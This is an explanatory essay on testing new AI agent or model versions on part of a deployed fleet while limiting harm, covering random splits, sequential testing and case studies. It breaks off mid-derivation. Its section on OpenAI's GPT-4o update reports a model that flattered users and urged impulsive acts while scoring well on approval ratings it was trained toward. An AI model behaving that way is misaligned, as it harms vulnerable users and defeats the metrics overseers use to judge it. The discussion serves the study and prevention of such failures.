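# Comparing versions of an AI system by splitting a deployed fleet, with a limit on harm

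## What is compared, and what a limit on harm can mean

Companies that run large software systems usually put a new version on a small part of the system first, watch how it performs, and then extend it or withdraw it. Engineers call this a canary release. An operator with many copies of an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser, a database or a payment system) can do the same by running a candidate version on part of the fleet, keeping the current version on the rest, and comparing how often each one fails.

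The operator wants a valid comparison, which requires running the new version a fair amount. But the operator also wants to keep the harm done during the comparison within a limit, which is a reason to run it as little as possible.

Most of the methods come from work on websites and streaming services or, separately, on autonomous vehicles. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* that the software literature on canary releases deals with user engagement and system performance, and that few people have worked out formally how it applies to machine-learning models in a changing environment.

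### The fleet and its failures

In a hypothetical fleet, 10,000 AI agents each do 100 tasks a day, or 1,000,000 tasks in all. The current version, A, fails harmfully in 1 task in 10,000, which is 100 harmful failures a day. The operator does not know the harmful failure rate of a candidate version, B, which is in fact three times as high. Running B on the whole fleet would cause 300 harmful failures a day, 200 more than A.

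A version is one candidate behaviour of the system. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, includes the model, prompt, memory and tools in a version, along with the logic that connects them and the rules that constrain the agent. Changing a line in the prompt therefore makes a new version even when the model stays the same.

A unit is one member of the fleet that receives a version. Here, each unit is an agent. In tests of streaming software, such as the example in *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), it is the viewer's device. Sometimes the operator cannot choose the unit. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) gives the example of an update to the kernel, the core of an operating system. A machine runs only one kernel at a time, so the machine has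 to be the unit.

The operator assigns versions to units but counts failures in tasks. A hundred tasks done by one agent share that agent's user, memory and tools, so they usually carry less information than a hundred tasks done by a hundred agents. In *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) found that a test that treated repeated observations of the same user as independent raised too many false alarms on data from Uber.

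Exposure is the amount of operation under a version whose safety is uncertain. If B runs on 1% of the fleet for a day, the exposure is 100 agents and 10,000 tasks. Over 100 days at the same share, it is 1,000,000 tasks, as many as the whole fleet does in one day. Restricting B to a small share of the fleet therefore does not limit exposure unless the duration is also limited.

The failure rate is the number of harmful failures divided by the number of tasks. The operator needs a rate because a single run gives little evidence. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026), a paper on how such systems reach production, notes that live agent runs are non-deterministic and therefore asks operators to separate real regressions from ordinary variation between runs. The variation is large when failures are rare. In 10,000 tasks, A produces one failure on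 average and B produces three. If the failures are independent, the chance of seeing exactly two is about 18% under A and 22% under B, so a day with two failures barely helps the operator tell A from B.

The operator also has to count each version's failures separately. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers, gives the example of a canary that takes 5% of traffic and fails 20% of the time. It adds only one percentage point to the overall error rate, which may be hard to tell from other sources of error. The increase is even harder to detect in the fleet of agents. With B on 5% of the fleet, the expected daily total rises from 100 failures to 110, but chance alone typically moves the total by about 10 in either direction. Counted separately, B has about 15 failures in 50,000 tasks and A has about 95 in 950,000, so B's failure rate is three times A's.

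Severity is how bad a failure is once it happens, and two versions with the same failure rate can differ greatly in severity. One may send a hundred wrong refunds a day, while the other sends ninety-nine and runs one command that deletes a customer's records. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a milder case at Netflix. Two versions can have the same average delay before a film starts while one has more very long delays, which Netflix's engineers treat as a severe fault even when they are infrequent. Google says in a footnote that its own calculation about failed requests leaves out incidents such as a data leak.

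Agents pose a further problem when a test is stopped, because rolling back restores the old configuration, as Lonkar notes, but cannot undo irreversible actions the agent has already taken in the outside world.

If $n$ is the exposure in tasks, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the failure rates, and every failure has the same severity $s$, then

$$\text{expected extra harm} = n\,(p_B - p_A)\,s .$$

For 10,000 tasks and $s = 1$, this gives 10,000 × 0.0002, or two extra failures. If there are different kinds of failure, the operator calculates this product for each kind and adds the results. The running example gives every failure the same weight unless otherwise stated.

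Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) say that for vehicles this could mean fatal accidents, all accidents, or events that could have led to an accident. They think the last option is usually preferable for safety work, but that an analyst may have to use serious accidents because those are the ones people report and log. An operator of agents who counts only the failures that customers complain about is making the same compromise, perhaps without realizing it.

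### Two things called sequential testing

The phrase "sequential testing" has two meanings, and *What is sequential testing*, a glossary page from the software vendor Amplitude, uses both.

One meaning is a one-after-another comparison, in which the fleet runs A for a week, then B for a week, and the operator compares the weeks. Google calls this before/after evaluation and considers it risky, because time is one of the biggest sources of change in what an operator measures. After a Monday release, for instance, the operator may be comparing a weekend with a business day. The method also puts the whole fleet on B at once. In the running example, this causes 200 extra failures on the first day, compared with two if B ran on 1% of the fleet for a day.

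The other meaning concerns how often the operator reads the results. An ordinary statistical test's stated false-alarm rate, say 5%, holds only for a single reading. Engineers with a live dashboard look every hour and stop when the difference seems large. Statisticians call this peeking, and each further look adds to the chance of a false alarm. Sequential analysis is the family of tests that keep their stated error rate however often anyone reads the results. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 1)* (2023) traces it to Abraham Wald's work of 1945 and to clinical trials.

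The one-after-another comparison is an alternative to the random split, in which the operator assigns A or B to each unit by chance and runs both versions over the same period. Sequential analysis can be used with either design, and Lindon and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues use it with the random split. In a one-after-another comparison, it would control false alarms caused by chance but not those caused by differences between the periods, such as between Sunday and Monday.

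### Three limits an operator might mean

"We will keep the harm within bounds" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

A limit on harm can mean a cap on exposure. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a guide to changing the prompts of language-model applications, recommends giving a changed prompt only 5–10% of traffic at first, watching for 24 to 48 hours, and rolling back at once if the measures get worse. For the fleet of agents, that means 50,000 to 200,000 tasks under B if nothing triggers a rollback. At B's true failure rate, this exposure brings 10 to 40 extra failures. But the operator does not know B's rate. If B had failed in 1 task in 100, the same exposure would have brought 495 to 1,980 extra failures without exceeding the cap.

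A limit on harm can mean a cap on expected extra harm, the quantity in the formula above. Google reasons this way when it treats the damage from a canary as proportional to the traffic exposed to the defect. To apply this cap, the operator needs an estimate of how bad B might be, either a worst case or a set of probabilities.

Or it can mean a cap on the probability that the total goes over a budget. Li, Mao and Bojinov, in *Balance Risk and Reward*, build an algorithm for phased releases around this version of the limit. The operator fixes a harm budget $H$, the largest total of extra harm that is acceptable, and a tolerance $\delta$, both before the test starts. With $X$ for the total extra harm, the requirement is, apart from notation,

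$$P(X > H) \le \delta .$$

They define the extra harm by taking the difference between each new-version unit's outcome and the outcome it would have had under the old version, then summing these differences. Nobody observes the second outcome, because a unit runs one version at a time. The operator has to estimate it from the units that stayed on the old version, so even how much of the allowed harm has already occurred is an estimate.

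To see how much these limits differ, suppose the operator adopts all three. B may run at most 10,000 tasks, the expected number of extra failures may be at most 20, and the chance of more than 20 extra failures may be at most 1%. The operator then considers three tests, each under a different belief about B.

| Test | Belief about B | Tasks under B | Expected extra failures | Chance of more than 20 extra | Limit broken |
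|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of fleet, one day | 98% likely as safe as A, 2% likely to fail 1 task in 20 | 10,000 | about 10 | about 2% | probability |
| 1% of fleet, one day | 99.5% likely as safe as A, 0.5% likely to fail every task | 10,000 | about 50 | about 0.5% | expected harm |
| 2% of fleet, one day | fails 3 tasks in 10,000, for certain | 20,000 | 4 | far below 1% | exposure |

Each test breaks one limit and keeps the other two. In the top row, the average stays within its limit because a small chance of about 500 extra failures is averaged with a large chance of none. The test in the middle row meets the probability limit but breaks the limit on the average, because 21 extra failures and 9,999 extra failures count equally as going over budget. The test in the bottom row is fairly harmless but breaks the exposure cap.

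One advantage of the exposure cap is that it limits the number of failed tasks however B behaves. If B is given ten thousand tasks, at most ten thousand can fail. This limits harm only if the harm from each failed task is also limited, which is plausible for an agent that drafts emails but much less so for one that can delete a database.

### Worse than A, or safe enough

An operator may know that B is no worse than A and still not know whether B should run. Davidovič and Beyer describe Google's automated service, which compares a canary with a control group and returns a pass or a fail on the question "Is the canary meaningfully worse?" They note that the service is not meant to establish whether the canary is healthy in absolute terms.

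For Bishop and colleagues, the real question is whether the chance of a mishap over some coming period, such as the next year of operation, is acceptably low. Answering it requires only one version of the system. They express the answer as a confidence horizon, which is how much further operation can pass without a mishap, at a chosen probability, given the record so far.

The two questions can have opposite answers. If B failed half as often as A, it would be the better version but still cause 50 harmful failures a day, which would be intolerable if the failures were wrong drug doses. The real B is three times worse than A, but might be acceptable if a failure is a misfiled calendar entry. The absolute question also cannot sensibly be whether this fleet will have no failures. With 100 expected each day under A, the chance of a day without any is about $e^{-100}$, which is effectively zero.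 The operator has to ask whether there will be too many failures, a variant that Bishop and colleagues allow for, or whether some rarer, more serious kind of mishap will occur.

Comparisons on their own also let standards slip. Suppose each of twelve successive releases fails 10% more often than the one before, a difference too small for a test to detect. The twelfth fails about 3.1 times as often as the original, slightly worse than B, yet no comparison has detected a decline. Lonkar guards against this by comparing a candidate with the current version on the main objective and with a fixed earlier reference on the capabilities that must not degrade. Google has another reason for keeping absolute measures alongside the comparison. A bad canary can make the control group worse too, through shared infrastructure, which shrinks the difference between them.

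### Four positions

There are roughly four views on how the operator should decide between A and B.

1. Lindon and colleagues, at Netflix, assign versions to units at random, run both over the same period, and stop as soon as a sequential test shows the candidate to be worse.
2. Li and colleagues, at Harvard and LinkedIn, raise the candidate's share in steps and choose the size of each step so that total extra harm probably stays within the budget.
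3. Bishop and colleagues, at City, University of London, follow one version and extend its operation on the strength of its mishap-free record, an approach that *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) takes up in current work on autonomous vehicles.
4. Lonkar wants the main evidence in hand before live exposure, from tests of a frozen candidate on fresh cases, and allows a small canary only after the candidate has passed.

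In practice, teams combine the Netflix and LinkedIn views. Zhao and colleagues at Uber, for example, run a sequential test inside a staged release. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant whose developers began with replay, in which only the old system answered users. They then moved to a canary on a small amount of live traffic, with immediate fallback to the old system, and after that expanded region by region and language by language. That last step limits exposure, but it is not a random split. Regions differ from one another, so a gap between a region on the new version and a region on the old one could come from either the version or the region.

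## The case for assigning versions at random over the same period

An operator who assigns versions at random does not need to know how regions, customers or tasks differ. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces the argument, which requires only a little algebra, to a 1923 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

### Why chance assignment works

Take one agent on one day. Under A it would have some number of harmful failures, and under B it would have some number, perhaps the same one. These are the agent's potential outcomes, written $Y_i(A)$ and $Y_i(B)$ for agent $i$. The effect of the version on that agent is $Y_i(B) - Y_i(A)$. Nobody sees both outcomes, so what the operator can hope to learn is the average effect over all $n$ agents:

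$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\{Y_i(B) - Y_i(A)\}.$$

In the running example, A causes 0.01 failures per agent per day and B causes 0.03, so $\tau$ is 0.02. Across 10,000 agents, that is 200 extra failures a day.

Suppose the operator draws $n_B$ agents at random for B and leaves the other $n_A$ on A. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if agent $i$ gets B and 0 if it gets A. The operator then takes the difference between the two group averages:

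$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Z_i\,Y_i(B) - \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-Z_i)\,Y_i(A).$$

Neyman treated the potential outcomes as fixed numbers, so that chance enters only through the $Z_i$. Every agent has the same probability of getting B, $n_B/n$, which is therefore the average value of $Z_i$ over all possible draws. The average value of $1-Z_i$ is $n_A/n$. Substituting these makes $n_B$ and $n_A$ cancel:

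$$E(\hat\tau) = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{n_B}{n}\,Y_i(B) - \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{n_A}{n}\,Y_i(A) = \tau.$$

An estimate is unbiased if its average over all possible draws equals the true value. The derivation does not require the agents to be alike, the tasks to be equally hard or the groups to be the same size, so it works with B on 1% of the fleet.

A toy case with four agents, two on each version, shows what unbiasedness does and doesn't promise.

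| Agent | Failures under A | Failures under B | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 4 | 2 |

There are six ways to choose two agents for B. They give differences of −1.5, −1, 3.5, 0.5, 5 and 5.5, which average 2. But none of the six differences is 2, and the two negative ones make B look safer than A.

Larger groups reduce this scatter. Neyman's formula for the variance of the estimate is

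$$\operatorname{var}(\hat\tau) = \frac{S_B^2}{n_B} + \frac{S_A^2}{n_A} - \frac{S_\tau^2}{n},$$

where $S_B^2$ and $S_A^2$ measure how much the potential outcomes vary between agents, and $S_\tau^2$ how much the individual effects vary. If failures in the fleet are independent, $S_B^2$ is about 0.03 and $S_A^2$ about 0.01. With B on 1% of the fleet for a day, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to the draw) is about 0.017, nearly as large as the effect of 0.02. It is at most about 0.008 with B on 5% and 0.003 with B on 50%. The comparison is valid at every share, but at the shares that keep harm low it is also vague.

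These figures leave out the last term of the formula, because nobody sees both outcomes for any agent and so nobody can estimate $S_\tau^2$. This tends to make the margin of error too wide. Statisticians usually consider that safe, but *A First Course in Causal Inference* warns that it can be dangerous when the outcome is a side effect, as it is for an operator looking for harmful failures, because a wide margin can hide a real harm. The omission can matter when B runs on half the fleet but hardly matters when it runs on 1%.

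Random assignment also allows a significance test, which the textbook credits to Ronald Fisher. Suppose B runs on 500 of the fleet's 10,000 agents, and 110 different agents each fail once in a day, 15 on B and 95 on A. If the version made no difference to any agent, the same 110 would have failed regardless of which agents were assigned to B, and an average of 5.5 of them would have been on B. A random draw of 500 agents would include 15 or more of them less than once in 1,000 draws, so the operator has good reason to think B is worse. The calculation needs no theory of how failures arise, but it does assume that the operator reads the result only once.

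Without random assignment, a harmful treatment can look helpful. The textbook simulates 500 patients and a treatment that makes them worse off by about half a unit on average. When a doctor who knows each patient's individual effect treats only those it won't hurt, the treated patients end up 2.2 units better off than the rest. When another doctor assigns treatment by coin flip, the treated patients end up 0.55 units worse off, which is close to the true average effect. An operator who gives B to the agents with the simplest tasks, or to the customers who ask for it, introduces a milder form of the first doctor's bias.

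### What the argument assumes

The algebra depends on agents assigned to B actually running B, and this can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing fault at the company, which develops the Claude models. Starting on August 5, 2025, the fault sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers configured for an upcoming feature. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

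The same fault would mislabel some of the tasks in a comparison, though Anthropic was not running one there. If a fifth of B's tasks ran on A without the operator knowing, B would appear to fail 2.6 times as often as A when the true figure is three times. The operator should still count those tasks under B. If agents fall back to A mainly on hard tasks, counting those tasks under A would give it an unfair share of the hard tasks, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

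"B" must also refer to a single version of the system. *A First Course in Causal Inference* calls this requirement consistency and gives the example of a smoking study in which the type of cigarette matters. If B is a new model and someone edits its prompt halfway through the test, $Y_i(B)$ does not have a single value.

The operator must record outcomes the same way in both groups. If B has improved logging that catches 90% of failures while A's catches 45%, B will appear to fail twice as often even if the two versions are equally safe. Relying on complaints can mislead in the same way, since users may complain less about a version that apologizes politely for a wrong refund than about one that makes the same mistake curtly.

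Finally, one agent's outcome must not depend on which versions the other agents run. This assumption, called no interference, can fail when agents share a database or a queue. A later section covers this problem.

If all this holds, the estimate applies to these agents over this period. It says nothing directly about next month's tasks.

### Why running one version after the other fails

An operator who runs A on an agent this week and B next week sees only one of the agent's two potential outcomes in each week. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives the example of a person whose headache stays when they take no aspirin and goes away when they take one later. The person before and the person after are two different experimental units, each with its own pair of potential outcomes, and the headache might have gone away anyway. The comparison is right only if the outcome without aspirin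 would have been the same at both times, an assumption that the textbook calls strong and fundamentally untestable.

Suppose, unlike in the running example, that A and B are equally safe and each fails in 1 task in 10,000. The fleet runs A in week one and has about 700 failures in 7,000,000 tasks. It runs B in week two, when customers happen to bring harder tasks that would raise either version's failure rate by half. B therefore has about 1,050 failures and looks 50% worse than A.

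A significance test would not reveal the bias. The gap of 350 failures is more than eight times its standard error, so the result would look like overwhelming evidence against B. A larger fleet would make the evidence look even stronger, because more data reduces the scatter but not the bias.

If the operator had instead split the fleet in half at random for both weeks, each version would have had about 350 failures in week one and 525 in week two. The harder tasks would have raised both counts equally.

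The error can also go the other way, which does more harm. If B really failed 50% more often, but week two's tasks were easy enough to cut all failure rates by a third, the failure rates in the two weeks would be the same and the operator would release B.

*Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) plots daily results from several marketing experiments at Amazon in which the company split traffic evenly at random. Performance varied significantly over time in all of them, with trends and cycles that followed no consistent pattern within or between experiments. The differences between the competing messages were more stable. A random split relies on that stability, and it can tolerate large changes in overall performance as long as the operator compares the versions at the same time. Agents' failure rates may drift more or less than clicks on advertisements do. But an agent's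 performance also depends on who is using it and for what, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to stay constant.

### When B's share changes during the test

An operator who wants to limit harm will usually start B on a small share of the fleet and raise that share later. Changes over time can then distort the comparison again, even though versions are assigned at random, unless the operator's analysis accounts for the changing share.

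Suppose again that A and B are equally safe. On day one B gets 1% of the tasks, and both versions fail in 1 task in 10,000. On day two B gets 50% of the tasks, which are harder, and both versions fail in 3 tasks in 10,000.

| | Tasks under A | Failures under A | Tasks under B | Failures under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day one | 990,000 | 99 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Day two | 500,000 | 150 | 500,000 | 150 |
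| Pooled | 1,490,000 | 249 | 510,000 | 151 |

When the two days are pooled, A fails in about 1.67 tasks in 10,000 and B in about 2.96. B appears to fail about 1.8 times as often because 98% of its tasks come from the bad day, compared with about a third of A's. Even if B failed 10% less often than A on both days, the pooled figures would show it failing 1.6 times as often. This reversal, where one version is better on every day but worse in the total, is an example of Simpson's paradox. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* reports that experimenters at Microsoft found it easy to pick the wrong winner this way when they gradually increased a new version's share.

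Comparing A and B within each day and then averaging the daily differences fixes this. Here both differences are zero, so their average is also zero.

Fiez and colleagues give a general form of this repair. They ask how much each version would have scored if it had received all the traffic. Applied to failures, the estimate for version $v$ is

$$\hat G_v = \sum_{t} \frac{r_{v,t}}{p_{v,t}},$$

where $r_{v,t}$ is the number of failures under version $v$ on day $t$ and $p_{v,t}$ is the probability that a task went to that version. For B this is 1/0.01 + 150/0.5, or 400. For A it is 99/0.99 + 150/0.5, also 400. They prove that the estimate is unbiased even if the operator sets each day's shares in the light of earlier results.

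It can be very noisy, though, as they also point out. B's single failure on day one counts as a hundred. If B had happened to fail three times that day, which happens about 6% of the time, the estimate for B would have been 600. They offer a steadier alternative that gives more weight to days when both versions have plenty of traffic. Day two would then have about 96% of the weight. This weighting is meant for cases where the difference between the versions is the same every day. If one version always fails three times as often as the other, the difference is not constant, because it grows on days when both fail more often. Still, any weighted average of the daily differences has the right sign if B is worse every day.

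The operator could also use only the data from the last stage, here day two. According to *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders*, on the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, this works only if the last stage is representative, which may mean running it for a full week. It is also harder if users keep the version they got on their first visit, because those who first appear in the last stage tend to be infrequent visitors. The post simulates two million users of a fantasy football site and raises a new design's share from 10% to 50% halfway through. The pooled data favour the new design, although it is worse. When the share stays at 10% throughout, the experimenter correctly keeps the old design.

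Multi-armed bandits automatically send more traffic to whichever version is ahead. This could limit harm by moving units off the worse version quickly, but it can also favour the worse version when performance changes over time. Fiez and colleagues describe a marketer who used a bandit to compare two messages. After eight days it was sending most of the traffic to message A. On day 14 the marketer found no significant difference between the messages, and later saw that B had done better on most days. Because the bandit used pooled averages, a change over time had looked like a difference between messages, and the bandit then collected too little data on B to correct the error. In simulations reported on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, a bandit of the same type earned fewer sign-ups than an ordinary fixed split in 267 of 300 runs. In a fleet of agents, a bandit could move units onto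 the more harmful version while appearing to protect them, and correcting the estimates afterwards would not undo the harm.

### Three separate changes to Claude Code

Some users complained that Claude Code was getting worse, and in April 2026 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium to shorten delays that could make the product look frozen. It restored the old default on April 7. On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so the model seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16 it added an instruction to the system prompt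 to keep answers short, which hurt code quality, and it removed the instruction on April 20.

| Period in 2026 | Changes in force |
|---|---|
| March 4 to March 26 | lower effort |
| March 26 to April 7 | lower effort, lost reasoning |
| April 7 to April 10 | lost reasoning |
| April 10 to April 16 | none of the three |
| April 16 to April 20 | short answers |

Each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, and Anthropic says that together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. The company began investigating in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its staff's use of the product nor its evaluations at first reproduced the problems.

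Comparing one week with the next would have been a poor way to measure each change's effect. Data from late March would mix the effects of two of the changes. The short-answers instruction went out on April 16, the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the instruction's effect from the model's. Anthropic eventually isolated the instruction's effect by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

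Random assignment could have separated the effects of the changes in live use. If each change had been assigned to users independently at random, the users who got the lower-effort change and those who didn't would have had, on average, the same mix of everything else. The postmortem reports no randomised comparison group for any of the three changes, though Anthropic may have had one.

A random split would probably have caught the lost-reasoning bug, but it is less clear how quickly. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce: an internal test of message queuing, and a change in how the product displays the model's thinking. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public builds. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. A random split measures the average effect across users' other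 settings and all their sessions, including those that never sat idle for an hour. If a bug doubles the failure rate in a tenth of sessions, the overall rate rises by only 10%, which takes far more data to detect than a doubling does. An operator could compare idle sessions separately, but would first have to suspect that they are at risk.

Anthropic's internal tests had already shown that changing to medium effort made answers slightly less intelligent and delays much shorter. The company thought the change was worthwhile, but users said it wasn't. A random split would have measured both effects more accurately, but it would not have settled which mattered more.

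### A valid comparison of the wrong thing

The main objection to relying on random splits is that a valid comparison can still measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that the company began releasing on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished releasing the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

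Before the release, OpenAI had run an A/B test, the industry's name for a random split, on a small number of users. Its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The results suggested that users liked the new version, and offline evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on that basis alone, and it chose to release it. It later said that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals to show the problem, and that none of its pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy.

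Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later reported in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that OpenAI tested a handful of candidates on users and that one, known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees told them that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to keep the conversation going and gave too much praise.

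The two accounts differ on one point. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss it. If the employees are right, OpenAI had identified the problem before the release and could have looked for it in the test data. Neither account gives the size of the test groups or of the differences between them.

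Nothing in either account suggests that the random split itself went wrong. HH probably did make people return more often. But flattery plausibly raises both return visits and harm, so a harmful change can look like an improvement when judged by return visits. More users, or a longer test with the same measures, would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

OpenAI's A/B tests were also a less independent check than they seemed. OpenAI says that the update's training included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the tests used the same kind of ratings. A model trained to earn approval is likely to do well on a test of approval, whatever else has changed.

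The rollback did not fully solve the problem either. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of the versions that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called too sycophantic, but OpenAI did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. A comparison between HH and GG could have shown which was more sycophantic, but not that GG was acceptable.

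The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI set February 13, 2026, as the date for retiring GPT-4o, and that a California judge had ruled to consolidate 13 lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and one killing among ChatGPT users. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* cautions that reports linking the model to deaths do not establish direct causation. That is fair, since some users of any product this popular will have a crisis whatever it does. A random split can answer this kind of causal question if someone records signs of distress in both groups.

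### What the operator can add, and what it costs

A defender of random splits can reply that the problem in the GPT-4o case was what OpenAI measured, and that an operator can choose measures of harm before the test starts. The harm was foreseeable. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries note. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

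Measuring harm in live use is also feasible, at least for a company the size of OpenAI. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a new version raised that rate by half, to 0.105%. An operator would need about 112,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a conventional 5% test. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so both groups together would be about 0.03% of them. But about 39 more people in the group on the new version would show such signs than if that group had used the old one. The operator has to decide beforehand whether that increase is acceptable for the sake of measuring the difference.

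The reply only covers harms that somebody has thought of. Adding measures covers more harms, but it also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent measures, each tested at 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. The operator can compensate by making each test stricter, but then needs more exposure to detect the same harm.

The second part of the reply is to follow users for longer. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. An answer that pleases on the first day may do harm after a month of daily conversations, which a one-day test can't detect. Anthropic now plans "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before going further, along with gradual rollouts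 for any change that might make the model less intelligent. But a longer test exposes users to more harm if the change is bad. In the running example, keeping B on 1% of the fleet for four weeks causes 56 extra failures, compared with two for a single day.

Qualitative findings are sometimes a more useful warning than any metric. OpenAI has committed to blocking releases on the basis of such findings even when the A/B results look good, and to giving more weight to hands-on testing. This would have helped with HH, but it is harder to say how it works as a general rule. Testers who say that a model feels off may be noticing a real danger or only an unfamiliar style, and some of OpenAI's testers were more concerned about the change in tone. Nobody knows how often such judgements are wrong. Hands-on use can also miss problems, as it did when Anthropic tested its short-answers instruction internally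 for several weeks without noticing one.

An operator could make these judgements easier to weigh by showing testers conversations from A and B in random order, without labels, and asking which ones worry them and why. OpenAI also plans an early test phase that users can opt into. Volunteers may well describe problems that ratings miss, but they are not a random sample of users. Comparing them with everyone else would repeat the first doctor's mistake. The operator would have to assign A and B at random among the volunteers, and even then the result would hold only for people who volunteer.

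## The case for watching continuously and stopping early

An operator with a fair comparison still has to decide when to check the results. If B is bad, waiting for a planned end date lets it go on causing failures after the evidence against it is clear. Checking continuously and stopping as soon as B looks worse would limit those failures, but doing this with an ordinary significance test is peeking, which raises the chance of stopping when B is actually no worse.

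### Why repeated readings cause false alarms

Suppose A and B are equally safe and each runs on half the fleet. Each harmful failure is then as likely to come from B as from A, like a coin toss. An operator who waits for 5 failures and raises an alarm if all 5 came from B will raise a false alarm 3.1% of the time. Waiting for 8 failures and requiring at least 7 from B gives a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, and waiting for 11 and requiring at least 9 gives 3.3%. Each test meets a 5% standard, but an operator who runs all three and stops at the first alarm has a false-alarm rate of 6.3%.

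More readings raise the false-alarm rate further. B's count drifts away from half the total by chance, and the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of failures. An ordinary test raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a fixed multiple of its typical size. This is unlikely at any given moment, but certain eventually if the operator keeps watching. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) puts the false-alarm rate of unlimited peeking at 100%. It also says that peeking can more than double the stated rate with 10,000 observations, which is common in online tests.

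Simulations have given much worse results than that. Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons of two identical versions, testing after every new pair of observations up to 5,000 per version. Two standard tests, each set to a 5% false-alarm rate, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 runs, while a sequential test raised none. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), which covers surveys where people choose between hypothetical profiles, reports false alarms in about 35% of simulations by the 2,500th respondent, compared with under 5% for a sequential test.

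### Wald's test, step by step

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two explanations of the same data. Here, one explanation is that B is as safe as A, and the other is that B fails three times as often. The operator calculates how probable the observed failures would be under each explanation and divides one probability by the other to get the likelihood ratio.

Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, do this using only the version that each failure came from. If B handles a share $f$ of the tasks and fails $r$ times as often as A, the chance that the next failure comes from B is

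$$\theta = \frac{f r}{f r + 1 - f}.$$

With B on half the fleet, this is 0.5 if B fails as often as A and 0.75 if B fails three times as often. The formula depends on the failure rates only through their ratio, so harder tasks that raise both rates by the same factor don't change the result. Lindon and Malek recount a similar example from Wald, in which someone fires an original and a modified gun at a target at the same moment so that any gust of wind affects both.

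The operator then takes the failures one at a time. A failure in B is 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, times as probable if B is three times worse than if the versions are equally safe. A failure in A is 0.25/0.5, or half, as probable. After $b$ failures in B and $a$ in A, the likelihood ratio is

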